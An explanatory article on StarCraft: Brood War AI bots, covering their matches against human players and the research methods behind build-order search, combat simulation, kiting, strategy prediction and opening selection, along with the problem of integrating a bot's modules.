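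The match with Djem5 was somewhat unfair to the bots, as the organisers acknowledged. The bots' programmers had built them for tournaments of thousands of games, where a bot can try a risky opening, learn from the loss and still do well. The organisers also forgot to copy tscmoo's notes after its first game, so the bot repeated the opening that had just failed, which casts doubt on one of the seven results. However, Djem5 was not the strongest opponent available. *StarCraft bots*, a site by a bot author, describes two Korean former professionals as far stronger.

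The bots did better against weaker players. Tscmoo and krasi0 had beaten D-ranked and even some C-ranked players on iCCup, but after one or two games those players found the bots' mistakes and won most of the rest. A bot's level against people therefore depends on how many games the person plays against it. Churchill similarly thought in 2013 that bots could surprise amateurs in a single game but would lose a best-of-seven match.

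### An experiment with 45 players

Weber's group ran its bot EISBot through 250 games against people on iCCup, but testing one bot could not show whether bots were improving from year to year. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, later tested 18 leading entries from AIIDE 2011 to 2015 against 15 novices, 15 medium players and 15 experts. Each person played one game against each of six bots, and each bot met five people from each group, for a total of 270 games.

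People won 237 of the 270 games against bots, or 88 per cent. Novices lost 25 of their 90 games, medium players 7 and experts 1. The experts included semi-professionals and a former trainee of a professional team, who were strong but below the level of professional league players. The researchers had to group 29 of the 45 participants based on a single test game, so the boundaries between the groups are rough. The format favoured the bots because nobody played the same one twice.

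After each game the players rated the bot from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Unit control averaged 3.0 and build order 2.8, while the other five criteria, including decision-making and production, averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. Most experts complained that bots stuck to their plan after scouting, fought on ground that favoured the enemy, and gave up important positions to avoid small losses. Kim and colleagues attribute the last fault to bots that judge a fight only by the units lost in it. The Zergling chase was the opposite mistake, because the army pursued a fight of no value, but in both cases the bot failed to consider how the fight would affect the rest of the game.

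The study is best known for comparing these ratings with the bots' results against each other. The researchers ran a new tournament of 9,450 games among 15 of the 18 bots, leaving out three from 2011 that no longer worked with the software. Entries from 2015 took the first five places, so bots had clearly become better at beating other bots. Yet there was almost no correlation (0.05) between a bot's win rate and people's rating of its overall performance. Skynet did poorly in the tournament but received high ratings, while Overkill did well but received low ones. Average ratings hardly changed from the bots of 2011 to those of 2015, and the researchers concluded that there had been little progress from a human standpoint.

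The data are too limited to support that conclusion. With only 15 bots, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative. The ratings also measure how well a bot seemed to play, not how often it won. The game results suggest some improvement. The 2015 entries played a third of the games and had 45 per cent of the bots' wins, which means they won about 17 per cent of their games, compared with 10 per cent for the older bots. This difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that the bots had stopped improving.

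### Nine games at Sejong University

The only documented match between bots and an active professional took place in Seoul on 31 October 2017. The professional, Song, had won at the World Cyber Games in 2007. He faced ZZZKBot and tscmoo, which placed first and second at CIG in 2017, and MJBOT, which Kyung-Joong Kim's laboratory had been developing since June to beat novice and middle-level players. Song and two other people each played every bot once.

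Čertický and colleagues report that Song won all three of his games and the middle-level player lost all three. The novice lost to ZZZKBot and tscmoo but beat MJBOT because a bug prevented it from finishing the game. Without the bug, the two non-professionals might not have won any games.

Newspapers counted a fourth victory for Song. *AI still has long way to go* (Lee, 2017) lists it as a win over Facebook's CherryPi and puts his total playing time at under 30 minutes. A week earlier, *AI StarCraft match next week* (The Korea Times, 2017) had announced only the other three bots, so the CherryPi game was probably a late addition outside the nine games. MJBOT lasted about ten minutes, and the others lost in less than six. *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming* (Tyson, 2017) reports that Tscmoo reached 19,000 actions a minute. A fast professional manages about a fortieth of that rate.

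Song told Lee that the bots' styles were "structured and stereotyped" and that their decisions in combat had loopholes, though MJBOT had prepared for his attacks better than he expected. Jones reports in *Artificial intelligence still can't beat pro human players at 'Starcraft'* that Song also called one opponent's defensive unit control "stunning". His impressions match the ratings in Kim's study, where unit control scored highest.

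Nine games, with one person at each level and one game for each pairing, are weak evidence by themselves. Someone who would win only 37 per cent of games against these bots in the long run would still win three in a row about one time in twenty, and a player who usually beat them could have lost all three. The case for a wide gap between bots and professionals rests on Song's games agreeing with the earlier matches, in which Bakuryu, Oh and Djem5 also won easily.

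The middle-level player's defeats are harder to explain, since medium players in Kim's study had lost only 7 games in 90. At that rate, a player would lose three games in a row about once in 2,000 attempts, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The bots of 2017 may have been much stronger than those of 2011 to 2015, or this player may have been weaker than the study's medium group. Kim told Lee that MJBOT had lost most of its practice games against 20 people before the event, which hints that the player was weaker.

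### Where the bots stand now

In 2018 Churchill, who organised AIIDE and had written a winning bot, told MIT Technology Review that bots could beat some amateurs but were nowhere near the experts, and that the gap between amateurs and top professionals was enormous. "We aren't even close," he said. The matches played up to then support his assessment.

There appears to be no published match from 2019 to 2026 between a human player of known rank and a leading Brood War bot, including Stardust, PurpleWave, BananaBrain and the later versions of krasi0. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster rank in 2019, but that was in StarCraft II.

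The newer bots are stronger than the ones Djem5 beat, as UAlbertaBot's fall down the AIIDE ranking shows. It is unknown how much of that improvement would carry over to games against people, because a bot can climb the rankings by countering other bots' habits. The best current bots can probably beat most casual players and many regular amateurs, at least in a first game. Top professionals are probably still better than the bots. The competition's organisers still thought so in 2024, but the last recorded games to test this were Song's in 2017.

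Two forecasts also remain untested. Song thought in 2017 that people might start losing to bots within three to four years if large companies put more staff on the problem. Churchill guessed in 2013 that bots would need at least five to ten years to win a best-of-seven match against a player like Flash, a Korean professional, at his peak. He added that there might be no good Brood War players left by then.

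## Parts of the game that had working solutions

The complete bots lost to strong players, but several of their parts did well when researchers tested them separately. By 2013 programs could plan openings that were about as fast as those professionals played, and could often identify an expert's strategy several minutes before it was in place. These problems were "solved" only in the sense that a method reached its goal under the assumptions of its own test, and those assumptions removed much of what makes the full game hard.

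### Build orders

The two players rarely meet in the first minutes of a game, and a player who produces a given force sooner has an advantage. In *A First Look at Build-Order Optimization* (2006), Kovarsky and Buro thought that low-level control had advanced so far that the missing piece of a complete RTS program was a module for global planning, and they started with the opening. Churchill and Buro took up the problem for StarCraft in *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* (2011). A person or another module must choose a set of units and buildings, and their program then looks for the sequence of orders that produces all of them in the shortest time.

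The program represents each order by its duration and by what it requires, occupies, uses up and produces. Training a Dragoon takes 600 frames, or 25 seconds. It requires a technology building called the Cybernetics Core and, until the Dragoon is finished, occupies a Gateway, where Protoss ground troops train. It uses up 125 minerals, 50 gas and 2 units of supply. A state of the game consists of the clock, everything the player owns, the orders in progress, and the number of workers on each resource.

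To keep the calculation fast, Churchill and Buro ignored the trips of individual workers. They assumed that each worker brings in 0.045 minerals or 0.07 gas per frame, rates they took from professional games. They also added four seconds for each new building to account for the worker's walk to the site.

If income is steady, the program can skip the time between orders. It calculates the earliest moment when the player could give a particular order, moves the clock to that moment and gives the order. It never includes waiting as a separate option, because saving money cannot help the player reach a fixed goal sooner. The length of the search therefore depends on the number of orders, not the number of frames.

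The search follows one sequence to the goal, records the finishing time, and then goes back to try others. For each unfinished sequence, it calculates a lower bound on the time the rest of the plan will take. This bound is the larger of two figures, the total duration of the prerequisites that must be completed one after another and the time needed to gather the resources the goal still requires. If the time so far plus the bound is no shorter than the best finishing time found, the program abandons the sequence. Since the bound is never too high, this cannot discard a better plan.

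Suppose a Terran player has ten workers and 150 minerals, and wants four Marines. In round numbers, the workers gather 10 minerals a second. A barracks costs 150 minerals and takes 50 seconds to build, and an idle barracks can train a Marine in 15 seconds for 50 minerals. The example ignores supply and walking time.

A player who builds one barracks starts it at once and trains Marines one after another from second 50, so the fourth is ready at second 110. The search then tries adding a second barracks, which the player can afford at second 15 and finishes at second 65. The first barracks produces Marines at seconds 65, 80 and 95, and the second produces one at second 80. This plan takes 95 seconds, 15 fewer than the first, even though the second barracks costs three times as much as a Marine.

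Next, the search tries a sequence that begins with four new workers. The base trains one worker at a time and each takes 12 seconds, so the fourth cannot start before second 36. The player would still need a barracks and at least one Marine, which together take 65 seconds. No plan that starts this way can finish before second 101, so the program drops all such plans without working out how many barracks they would include.

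Real goals are much larger, so the program also relies on shortcuts. It limits the number of buildings of each type to what the goal could use, and it can give certain orders in pairs, since professionals often train workers or fighters in batches. Pairing orders can make the program miss the best plan, but it made a late-game goal such as two Carriers manageable with little time lost.

To test the program, Churchill and Buro took 100 recorded games by Protoss players, 35 featuring four named professionals and the rest from high-level tournaments. They extracted 520 build orders, stopping at about seven minutes or when the player lost a unit. The program was given what the player had made in each stretch of up to 120 seconds and had to produce the same things faster. For build orders of up to about four minutes, the full search's plans matched or beat the human time in nine cases out of ten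 and were at least 3 per cent faster in three-quarters of cases. For longer ones, up to about eight minutes, three-quarters of its plans were no more than 4 per cent slower than the human's. The search was also fast enough to use during a game. Even for the longer build orders, nine out of ten searches took less than 18 per cent of the playing time they planned.

The comparison favoured the program. As Churchill and Buro acknowledge, the professionals may have changed their minds halfway, while the program knew the final list from the start. The list also did not record why the player wanted each item. A professional may train a Zealot at minute three because a rush could arrive at minute four, but the program may delay that Zealot until the end of the stretch if this saves time overall. The program plans as though no enemy will interfere, as *StarCraft bots* points out, and a bot has to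 run it again for a new plan when one does. It also assumes it can spend all of the player's money, although other modules may need some of it.

Even within these limits, speed remains a problem for large goals. Stanley and Churchill later compared 17 ways of ordering the search on ten goals, and still describe finding an optimised build order for an arbitrary goal as an open problem.

### Combat

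When two armies meet, a bot has to decide whether to fight and what each unit should do. It cannot test its options in StarCraft itself, because BWAPI runs the game at no more than about 800 frames a second, and a search may need to try tens of thousands of moves within the 42 milliseconds of one frame. Churchill and Buro's *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft* presents SparCraft, a free substitute that simulates StarCraft combat at millions of unit actions a second.

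For each unit, SparCraft stores its type, position, remaining hit points (how much damage it can still take), and the times when it can next fire and next move. It models armour, weapon types and upgrades, but not fog of war, acceleration, spells, or units that carry other units. It also lets units pass through one another, so it cannot represent a wall of Zealots like the one Djem5 used against UAlbertaBot.

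The simplest way to use a simulator is a playout. The bot copies the current situation, lets both sides fight by a fixed rule until one side is dead, and checks which side won. In an invented example, the bot has two heavy units with 100 hit points each, which do 20 damage every two seconds. The enemy has six light units with 40 hit points each, which do 5 damage every second. All units are in range, and each side concentrates its fire on one target at a time.

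| Second | Light units firing | First heavy unit | Second heavy unit | Light units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 70 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | dead | 100 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | dead | 80 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | dead | 60 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | dead | 40 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | dead | 25 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | dead | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | dead | dead | 3 |

Against six light units, the bot loses both of its units and three enemies survive, so it should retreat. Against five, the same rules predict that the bot wins with one heavy unit left at half health, so it should attack. One unseen enemy in the fog therefore changes the right decision from attacking to retreating.

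Older programs used formulas in place of playouts. One of them multiplies each unit's hit points by its damage per second and adds up the results for each side. In the example this gives 2,000 for the bot and 1,200 for the six light units. A better version takes the square root of the hit points first:

Advantage = Σ √(hit points) × damage rate (own units) − Σ √(hit points) × damage rate (enemy units)

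This comes to about 200 against 190, which still favours the side that loses. Both formulas overvalue a few strong units because they don't account for how quickly a side's firepower falls as its units die.

A playout with a fixed rule shows what happens if everyone follows the rule, but a good player may do something else. Finding the best play is very hard in general. Furtak and Buro proved in 2010 that deciding who survives is PSPACE-hard even when no unit can move, and nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-hard problems. In *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios* (2012), Churchill, Saffidine and Buro therefore looked for good play within a strict time limit.

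Researchers adapted alpha-beta search, the standard method of chess programs, to StarCraft combat. The method saves time by skipping moves that cannot change the result. On most frames every unit is busy moving or reloading, so the adapted search jumps to the next moment when a unit can act. StarCraft players also act at the same time, whereas alpha-beta search needs them to take turns. The program therefore lets one side choose first but applies its orders only after the other side has chosen, so two units that shoot each other at the same moment can both die. The side that chooses second still has a small advantage, because it can respond to a choice it could not see in a real game. When the search reaches its depth limit, the program estimates who is ahead by using a formula or simulating the rest of the fight.

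The opponents were seven scripts, or simple rules. One moves and fires at random, and others attack the closest or the weakest enemy in range. The strongest attacks the enemy with the most damage output for its remaining hit points, and avoids shooting enemies that other units are already about to kill. Identical armies of two to eight units started in mirrored positions on an open plane, with everything in view. The search had 5 milliseconds for each decision, and each result came from 365 battles. A draw counted as half a win. The search with playouts scored 0.92 on average and 0.87 against the strongest script. It averaged 0.59 with the simple formula and 0.80 with the square-root version. When the search was also given its opponent's script, it scored between 0.95 and 1.00.

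Large battles still had too many combinations of orders to search, because each added unit multiplies the number. Portfolio Greedy Search, which Churchill and Buro introduced along with SparCraft, avoids examining these combinations by giving each unit one of two scripts, the strongest one above or one that backs away while reloading. It then goes through the units one by one, tries each script in a complete playout and keeps the better one. For 50 units, one pass takes about 100 playouts.

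Churchill and Buro tested the method against alpha-beta search and UCT, a search that examines promising moves more often than others. Each decision had a limit of 40 milliseconds. When the two armies started apart and had to approach each other, the new method lost to alpha-beta with 8 units a side, scoring 0.32. With 50 a side, it scored 0.99 against alpha-beta and 0.92 against UCT. When the armies started mixed together within firing range, the methods were about equal, probably because movement hardly mattered. All three won every battle against the scripts. But the time limit was nearly a whole frame, and a bot playing a full game needs part of each frame for its other modules.

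Success in a simulator may not carry over to the real game. *Incorporating Search Algorithms into RTS Game Agents* (Churchill and Buro, 2012) tested the alpha-beta method in both, with 200 battles for each of eight arrangements of units. The method won every battle in the simulator but averaged 0.84 in StarCraft, and only 0.65 with two Dragoons against six Zerglings. One cause was that the opponents were not quite the same, since the real battles were against StarCraft's built-in AI, whose exact rules are unknown. Another was timing, because StarCraft cancels a shot if the unit receives a new order before the damage occurs, and BWAPI does not report the exact frame when that happens. Churchill and Buro extracted the timings from the game's animation files, but the game still did not behave exactly as they had calculated.

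These tests all measured whether a side won its battle, not whether the battle was worth fighting, so a better combat search would not have stopped Skynet's army from chasing Bakuryu's Zerglings.

### Hitting while staying out of reach

A fast unit with a long-range weapon can beat a stronger short-range unit by firing, running away while it reloads, then turning to fire again. Players call this kiting. According to Churchill and Buro, a Dragoon needs 23 frames between shots but has to stand still for only 7 of them, leaving 16 to run.

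Whether kiting works depends on how far each unit moves between shots. Suppose a unit has a range of five squares, runs at four squares a second, and fires every two seconds. It stands still for half a second to fire, so it covers six squares between shots. A pursuer that runs at three squares a second also covers six and never catches up. A pursuer that runs at three and a half gains one square per shot, so a gap of five squares shrinks to one after four shots, and kiting gives the unit only a few free hits.

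A potential field is a common way to decide where the unit should run. Every object on the map adds a positive or negative value to the positions around it. When the unit's weapon is ready, an enemy adds the highest value at exactly the unit's firing range, so the unit approaches to that distance and stops. While the weapon reloads, the enemy adds a negative value that grows as the distance shrinks. Cliffs and friendly units add small negative values so that the unit keeps clear of them. The unit adds up the values at each neighbouring position and moves to the one with the highest total, so it retreats while reloading without a separate rule for retreating.

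An influence map stores similar information on a grid that all units share. Each square might hold the total damage per second that enemies could do to a unit standing there. A square that two Zealots can reach would then hold twice the value of a square that only one can reach, and a safe square would hold zero. A retreating unit moves towards low values, and a pathfinding module can use the same grid to find a route around a defended area.

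Both methods are fast because a unit examines only its surroundings, but this can also lead it into a dead end, where every neighbouring position looks worse than its own even though the enemy is about to arrive. Programmers can reduce this problem by penalising positions the unit has just left, or by searching for a longer route, though the search takes more time.

Uriarte and Ontañón built a kiting system based on influence maps in 2012. They designed it for one unit fighting another, but Churchill and Buro report that it scaled up well to four Vultures (fast Terran vehicles with a ranged weapon) against six Zealots. The Zealots followed a script, whereas a human player would probably stop chasing after a few shots or send some units around to cut off the retreat.

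Kiting, or retreating between shots, is harmful in the wrong fight. In Churchill and Buro's tests inside StarCraft, a simple kiting script scored 0.99 with three Vultures against three Zealots and 0.94 with two Dragoons against six Zerglings, beating the alpha-beta search both times. But when eight Dragoons fought eight others, retreating gave no protection and delayed the next shot, and the script scored 0.11 to the search's 0.96. Unit movement therefore had a good solution for a known type of fight, but the bot had to recognise the type first.

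### Predicting the opponent's strategy

A bot that knows what its opponent is planning can prepare the right defence before the attack. In *A Data Mining Approach to Strategy Prediction*, Weber and Mateas (2009) tried to learn to predict an opponent's plans from games played by people. They downloaded 5,493 replays (recordings of complete games) by professionals and top-ranked amateurs. For each player, they listed when that player first made each type of unit, building and upgrade. A Protoss player's list has 56 entries.

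Weber and Mateas then labelled each list with one of six strategies for the player's race, or as unknown, using rules based on expert play. The label depended on which advanced building the player made first. A Protoss player whose first advanced building was a Stargate, which produces flying units, got the label "Fast Air". To test a prediction at minute five, they deleted everything after that point and had several learning algorithms predict the label.

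Five minutes into a game, the best algorithm, which compares the game with stored examples, identified the player's strategy correctly 69 per cent of the time. At ten minutes another algorithm, which combines many simple rules, was right 91 per cent of the time. For about the first eight minutes the algorithms did better than the labelling rules, which only work once the decisive building exists. The algorithms could detect earlier signs of the strategy in the timing of other buildings.

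Accuracy varied widely between match-ups. At five minutes, the example-based algorithm was right in 49 per cent of games between two Protoss players and 83 per cent of games between two Zerg players. The second figure is less impressive because more than 70 per cent of games between Zerg players used the same strategy, so a program that always guessed that strategy would have been right that often.

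Weber and Mateas also predicted when a player would make a particular building or upgrade. In games against Terrans, their best method predicted the Lair, the building that opens the second level of Zerg technology, with an average error of 33 seconds. For the upgrade that makes Zerglings faster, no method had an average error below 2 minutes 49 seconds. Players usually buy that upgrade in response to an aggressive opponent, and the lists did not include the opponent's actions.

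These results are for a bot that can see everything its opponent has built. To imitate the fog of war, Weber and Mateas deleted up to half of the entries at random, and the share of correct predictions fell steadily as they deleted more. Synnaeve and Bessière designed a method around missing information for their bot BroodwarBotQ, and described it in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft* (2011).

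Their model asks which set of buildings the opponent probably owns, given the time and the buildings seen so far. From the replays it learns every set that experts actually had, 346 of them for Protoss, and a bell curve of when each set occurs. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(set | time, sightings) ∝ P(time | set) × P(set) × C

C is 1 if the set contains every building seen so far and 0 otherwise. Synnaeve and Bessière gave all sets the same starting probability P(set), so the bell curves mostly determine how probable each set is.

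Suppose a scout has seen a Pylon and a Gateway by minute three, and the replays contain only three sets of buildings that include both. One contains only those two, one adds a Cybernetics Core, and one adds a Forge. If the bell curves for these sets have heights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 at minute three, their probabilities are 20, 60 and 20 per cent, so the bot should assume there is probably a Core it has not seen. If the scout then finds a Forge, only the third set remains possible.

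Synnaeve and Bessière trained a model to predict a player's buildings, using nine-tenths of 8,806 replays of highly skilled players and keeping the rest for testing. They measured its error by counting the buildings that appeared in only one of the predicted and real sets. The model's most probable set was wrong by 0.5 buildings on average with everything visible and by 1.1 with 80 per cent of the observations missing, so it could reconstruct most of a base from limited information. It was less successful at predicting future buildings. If they allowed an error of one building, the most probable set stayed accurate for 1.2 buildings into the future with full information, but for only 0.16 with 80 per cent missing.

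*A Bayesian Model for Opening Prediction in RTS Games* describes a related model that predicts named openings. A program labels the replays with these openings semi-automatically.

Random gaps in what a bot sees are easier to handle than real fog of war. A real scout either gets into a base and sees many buildings together, or dies at the entrance and sees none. Opponents also hide the buildings that would reveal their plans. *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012) presents a model that deals with part of this problem. It represents what the opponent owns separately from how likely a scout is to see it, which depends on how much effort went into scouting. Not seeing a building is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist if the bot has hardly scouted, but good evidence if the bot has searched the whole base.

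None of these tests required the program to act on its prediction. In a real game, the bot must also know a counter and be able to carry it out in time.

### Choosing among prepared openings

A bot can select a strategy without understanding its opponent, using only its record of past games. However, an opening with a poor record may only have been unlucky, and the bot can find out only by risking more games on it.

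UAlbertaBot's formula, UCB1, deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each opening's win rate:

Score = w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here w is the number of games won with the opening, n is the number played with it, N is the total number played across all openings, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bot plays each opening once, then always picks the one with the highest score. The bonus is large for an opening with few games and shrinks as the bot plays it more. UCT, the search method from the combat tests, uses a similar formula to decide which moves to examine.

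The following records are invented:

| Opening | Won | Played | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zealot rush | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Fast expansion | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| Dark Templar attack | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The bot picks the fast expansion, although the rush has by far the best record. If the bot loses, the expansion's score falls to 1.46 and the bot next tries the Dark Templar attack, now at 1.68. If that also loses, its score falls to 1.39 and the bot returns to the rush, at 1.56. It has then used two games to test the alternatives, which would have been worthwhile if one of them had been better.

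The formula comes with a mathematical guarantee that the expected number of wins the bot gives up by trying worse openings grows only logarithmically with the number of games. The guarantee assumes that each opening's chance of winning stays the same, which is false when the opponent is also learning. It also counts lost wins only relative to always playing the best opening on the bot's own list.

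Predicting an opponent's plan and selecting an opening to counter it can achieve little when none of the available openings is a good answer. In 2018, Steamhammer played 100 games against SAIDA, that year's AIIDE winner. *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned* shows that Steamhammer predicted SAIDA's plan, a factory-based Terran strategy, in all 100 games and recognised it during play in 91. Steamhammer first tried its three prepared counters repeatedly and then went through other openings, 38 in all. It won three games, two of them with the same opening, which, judging by its name, was meant for games against Zerg.

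### What each test assumed

| Part | What the program received | What counted as success | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-order search | A fixed goal, a steady income, all the player's money | Reaching the goal quickly | The enemy, the choice of goal, the layout of the map |
| Alpha-beta combat search | Full view, equal armies of 2 to 8 units, open ground | Winning the battle | Economy, fog, collisions, whether the battle mattered |
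| Portfolio Greedy Search | Full view, equal armies of 8 to 50 units, nearly a whole frame of computing time | Winning the battle | Economy, fog, collisions, the needs of other modules |
| Kiting with influence maps | Fast units with longer range, enemies that follow a script | Winning the skirmish | Other kinds of fight, opponents that adapt |
| Strategy prediction from replays | Complete records up to a given minute, or records with random gaps | Naming the right strategy | The cost of scouting, deception, the response |
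| Bayesian model of buildings | Expert replays with random gaps | Few errors in the list of buildings | The cost of scouting, deception, the response |
| UCB1 | A fixed list of openings, many games against one opponent | Wins over the whole series | New openings, opponents that also learn, changes of plan during a game |

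## The view that the parts were badly joined

In 2013 a bot could plan an opening quickly and control a small fight well, and still rank below the average amateur. One explanation is that each module works in isolation, but play breaks down when two of them need the same units or money, or when one relies on an assumption that another has made false. UAlbertaBot's build-order search, for example, plans as though it could spend everything the bot has, which stops being true as soon as another module buys something.

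Ontañón and colleagues list the integration of modules among the field's open problems. In *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, Robertson and Watson (2014) point out that a player can spend minerals on the economy, the army or new production buildings, and that each choice affects the rest of the game. In a typical bot, each option belongs to "a different module that cannot assess the others' situations". They argue that a military chain of command does not easily solve this, because the commander at the top would have to understand every subproblem, and how they all interact, before giving an order. They also say that most papers on StarCraft AI avoid the issue by dealing with only one part of the game.

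### Levels and tasks

Ontañón and colleagues read the source code of seven bots from the AIIDE and CIG competitions and drew a diagram of the modules in each. Churchill and colleagues reprinted the analysis in 2016 almost unchanged. All seven designs rely on abstraction, divide-and-conquer, or both.

Abstraction divides the game by level of detail. A strategy module might choose an early attack with Zealots. A tactics module takes that choice as its goal and selects where the Zealots should gather and which base to attack. A control module takes the tactical order as its goal and picks a target for each Zealot. Working at one level makes each module's problem easier than the whole game. But the lower module receives an order without the reasons for it, so a control module ordered to destroy a building has no information about whether the building still matters.

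Divide-and-conquer splits the game by task, with a separate module for each, such as gathering resources, placing buildings, scouting and fighting. This works to the extent that the tasks are independent, but they are only partly so. A worker can't mine while it is scouting, and soldiers and buildings require the same minerals.

SPAR, from the University of Sherbrooke, uses only abstraction. Three modules analyse the situation, then a strategic module passes decisions to a tactical module, which passes them to a module that carries out actions. AIUR's design is nearly the opposite, with three separate army managers, one for quiet periods, one for defending its bases, and one for attacking. Skynet combines the methods. A top module commands several tactical modules, which queue tasks, and a separate module carries out each type of task.

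The table summarises the seven designs. A dash means that the survey describes no particular mechanism.

| Bot | How it divides the game | Who controls a unit | Who spends the money | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | By level | Chain of command | – | Strategic decision module |
| AIUR | Mostly by task | Arbitrator | Spend Manager | Random choice of mood |
| Skynet | Three levels, with tasks on the lower two | – | Rough priorities from the strategy | Scripted build order |
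| UAlbertaBot | By level in combat and production, otherwise by task | Game Commander | – | Build orders found by search |
| BroodwarBotQ | By level in combat, otherwise by task | Bidding | – | Scripted build order |
| Nova | By level in combat, by task in the economy | No arbitrator, shared blackboard | Rough priorities from the strategy | Fixed set of states and transitions |
| BTHAI | Two levels, with tasks on the upper one | – | First come, first served | Scripted builds and squad formations |

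### Who gets the unit

A Dragoon that receives opposite orders from two modules on alternate frames may carry out neither. The seven bots handle such conflicts in different ways, though some hardly address them.

Nova's modules coordinate mainly through a blackboard, a store of data that all of them can read and write. The strategy module posts its current plan there, and the others follow it. A blackboard makes it easy to share information, but it does not determine which module controls a unit, so two modules can read the same correct entry and still send one Dragoon in two directions. An outdated entry can also cause errors in every module that reads it.

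In BroodwarBotQ, groups bid for units. A group's bid depends on how useful the unit would be to it and how important the group's task is. Suppose a bid is the product of the two. An attacking group rates a Dragoon's usefulness at 0.6 and the importance of the attack at 0.8, so it bids 0.48. A defending group rates the usefulness at 0.9 and the importance of defence at 0.5, so it bids 0.45, and the Dragoon joins the attack. If the importance of defence were 0.55 instead, the defending group would bid about 0.50 and the Dragoon would join the defence. Bidding therefore guarantees that each unit belongs to only one group, but whether it is the right group depends on how well the bot's author can put a number on the value of defence at that moment.

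UAlbertaBot's Game Commander passes orders to one commander for the economy and another for combat, and these pass narrower orders to those below them. Robertson and Watson consider this fairly effective for armies, since controlling units is more hierarchical than the rest of the game. But the lower commanders have less information about the game and cannot coordinate with each other directly, so two squads can attack a base from both sides only if a commander above them has planned it.

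Even with its central commander, UAlbertaBot had trouble with units that served two purposes. Nova did very well against it at CIG 2012, and replays showed that Nova sometimes lured UAlbertaBot's workers into Nova's base and killed them, which ruined UAlbertaBot's economy. UAlbertaBot used workers to chase enemy scouts at the time, so a likely explanation is that the module controlling the chase did not account for the minerals those workers would have gathered. Ontañón and colleagues could not say how often this happened without watching every replay.

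Some tasks may have had no module to handle them. In the same competition, every bot sometimes failed to finish off an opponent it had already beaten, and the game ran until the time limit. A bot can have a good module for fighting but none for finding the last hidden building afterward.

### Who gets 400 minerals

Few bots had a method for dividing money among their modules. An invented example, with simplified prices and times, illustrates the consequences.

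Suppose a Protoss bot has 400 minerals, four Gateways and an income of 10 minerals a second. One module requests a new base, which costs 400, and another requests Zealots, which cost 100 each and take 25 seconds to train. A scout has just seen three enemy Zealots, which will arrive in 40 seconds. The bot grants a request only if it can pay the full price at once.

Under first come, first served, as in BTHAI, the result depends on which module makes its request first, and that may depend only on the order in which the program calls the modules. If the request for the base comes first, it takes all the money. The bot can then afford one Zealot at second 10, ready at second 35, and another at second 20, ready at second 45. Only the first is ready when the three attackers arrive.

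If the army comes first, the bot starts four Zealots immediately, has them all by second 25, and survives the attack. Its savings grow to 250 minerals while the Gateways are busy, but once they are free, the army module spends the money on more Zealots. Four Gateways can use up 16 minerals a second, which is more than the bot earns, so its savings never reach the 400 it needs for the base. As long as the requests for Zealots continue, the bot will never build the base, even if the enemy has stopped attacking and has expanded. Nobody programmed the bot to stay on one base, but it does so because it can always afford cheap items sooner than expensive ones.

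A bot with a central spending plan considers both requests before it spends anything. Three attackers are coming, so it buys three Zealots, which are ready at second 25, and saves the remaining 100 minerals for the base. It starts the base at second 30, when its savings reach 400. The base is half a minute late, but the bot has three defenders at home when the attack arrives.

AIUR's Spend Manager allocates the available money and sets what the managers for bases, production and construction make, instead of letting the bot's other managers take what they need. Nova and Skynet have a simpler version in which the strategy sets some priorities.

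A spending plan still depends on estimates from other modules. If six Zealots are coming and the scout has seen only three, the bot loses its three defenders and probably the new base. The bot also has to compare things that its modules measure differently. A combat simulator can predict which side will win a fight, and a build-order planner can predict when a base will be finished, but neither prediction is enough to decide how many minerals to spend defending the base.

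### A script at the top

Most, if not all, of the seven bots followed a script at the highest level. BTHAI and BroodwarBotQ read their build orders from prepared lists, and Skynet's build-order module was basically a script too. Nova moved between fixed states under fixed conditions. Ontañón and colleagues compare each bot to an interpreter that executes a strategy its author wrote in a small programming language. UAlbertaBot was a partial exception because it calculated its build orders. AIUR chose its mood at random, and in 2011 it kept that mood until the end of the game.

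A script limits the modules below it because they take their goals from it. Suppose the script calls for Zealots and the opponent switches to flying units, which Zealots cannot attack. A better production module will produce Zealots more quickly and a better control module will move them more skilfully, but neither will help against flying units. Even if a scout reports the flying units, the bot will not respond unless the script has a rule for that case.

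Changing plan during a game also takes more than changing one line of the script. The bot has to stop producing the old units and save for new buildings. It may have to hold its army back until the new units are ready, and find a use for the old ones in the meantime. The production, construction and combat modules must all change together, and a bot whose modules make separate decisions has no simple way to coordinate this.

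Skynet's 2–0 loss to Oriol Vinyals after the 2011 AIIDE tournament shows such a failure. In the first game Vinyals played Zerg and expanded early. Skynet attacked with a few Zealots, which according to Ontañón and colleagues was the best possible choice against that opening, and it almost won within minutes. But it then sent in its Zealots one at a time instead of grouping them, which gave Vinyals time to recover. He built Mutalisks and destroyed Skynet's base, which did not have enough defences against flyers. In the second game Skynet's Dragoons shot at harmless medics while Terran tanks destroyed them.

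These mistakes are of different kinds. Shooting medics before tanks is a fault inside one module, and better target selection would fix it. Sending Zealots one at a time looks more like a fault in the connection between production and combat, since each new unit went straight to the front. The published accounts don't show whether the missing air defence came from poor scouting, from a scouting report that never affected production, or from a script that included no response to Mutalisks.

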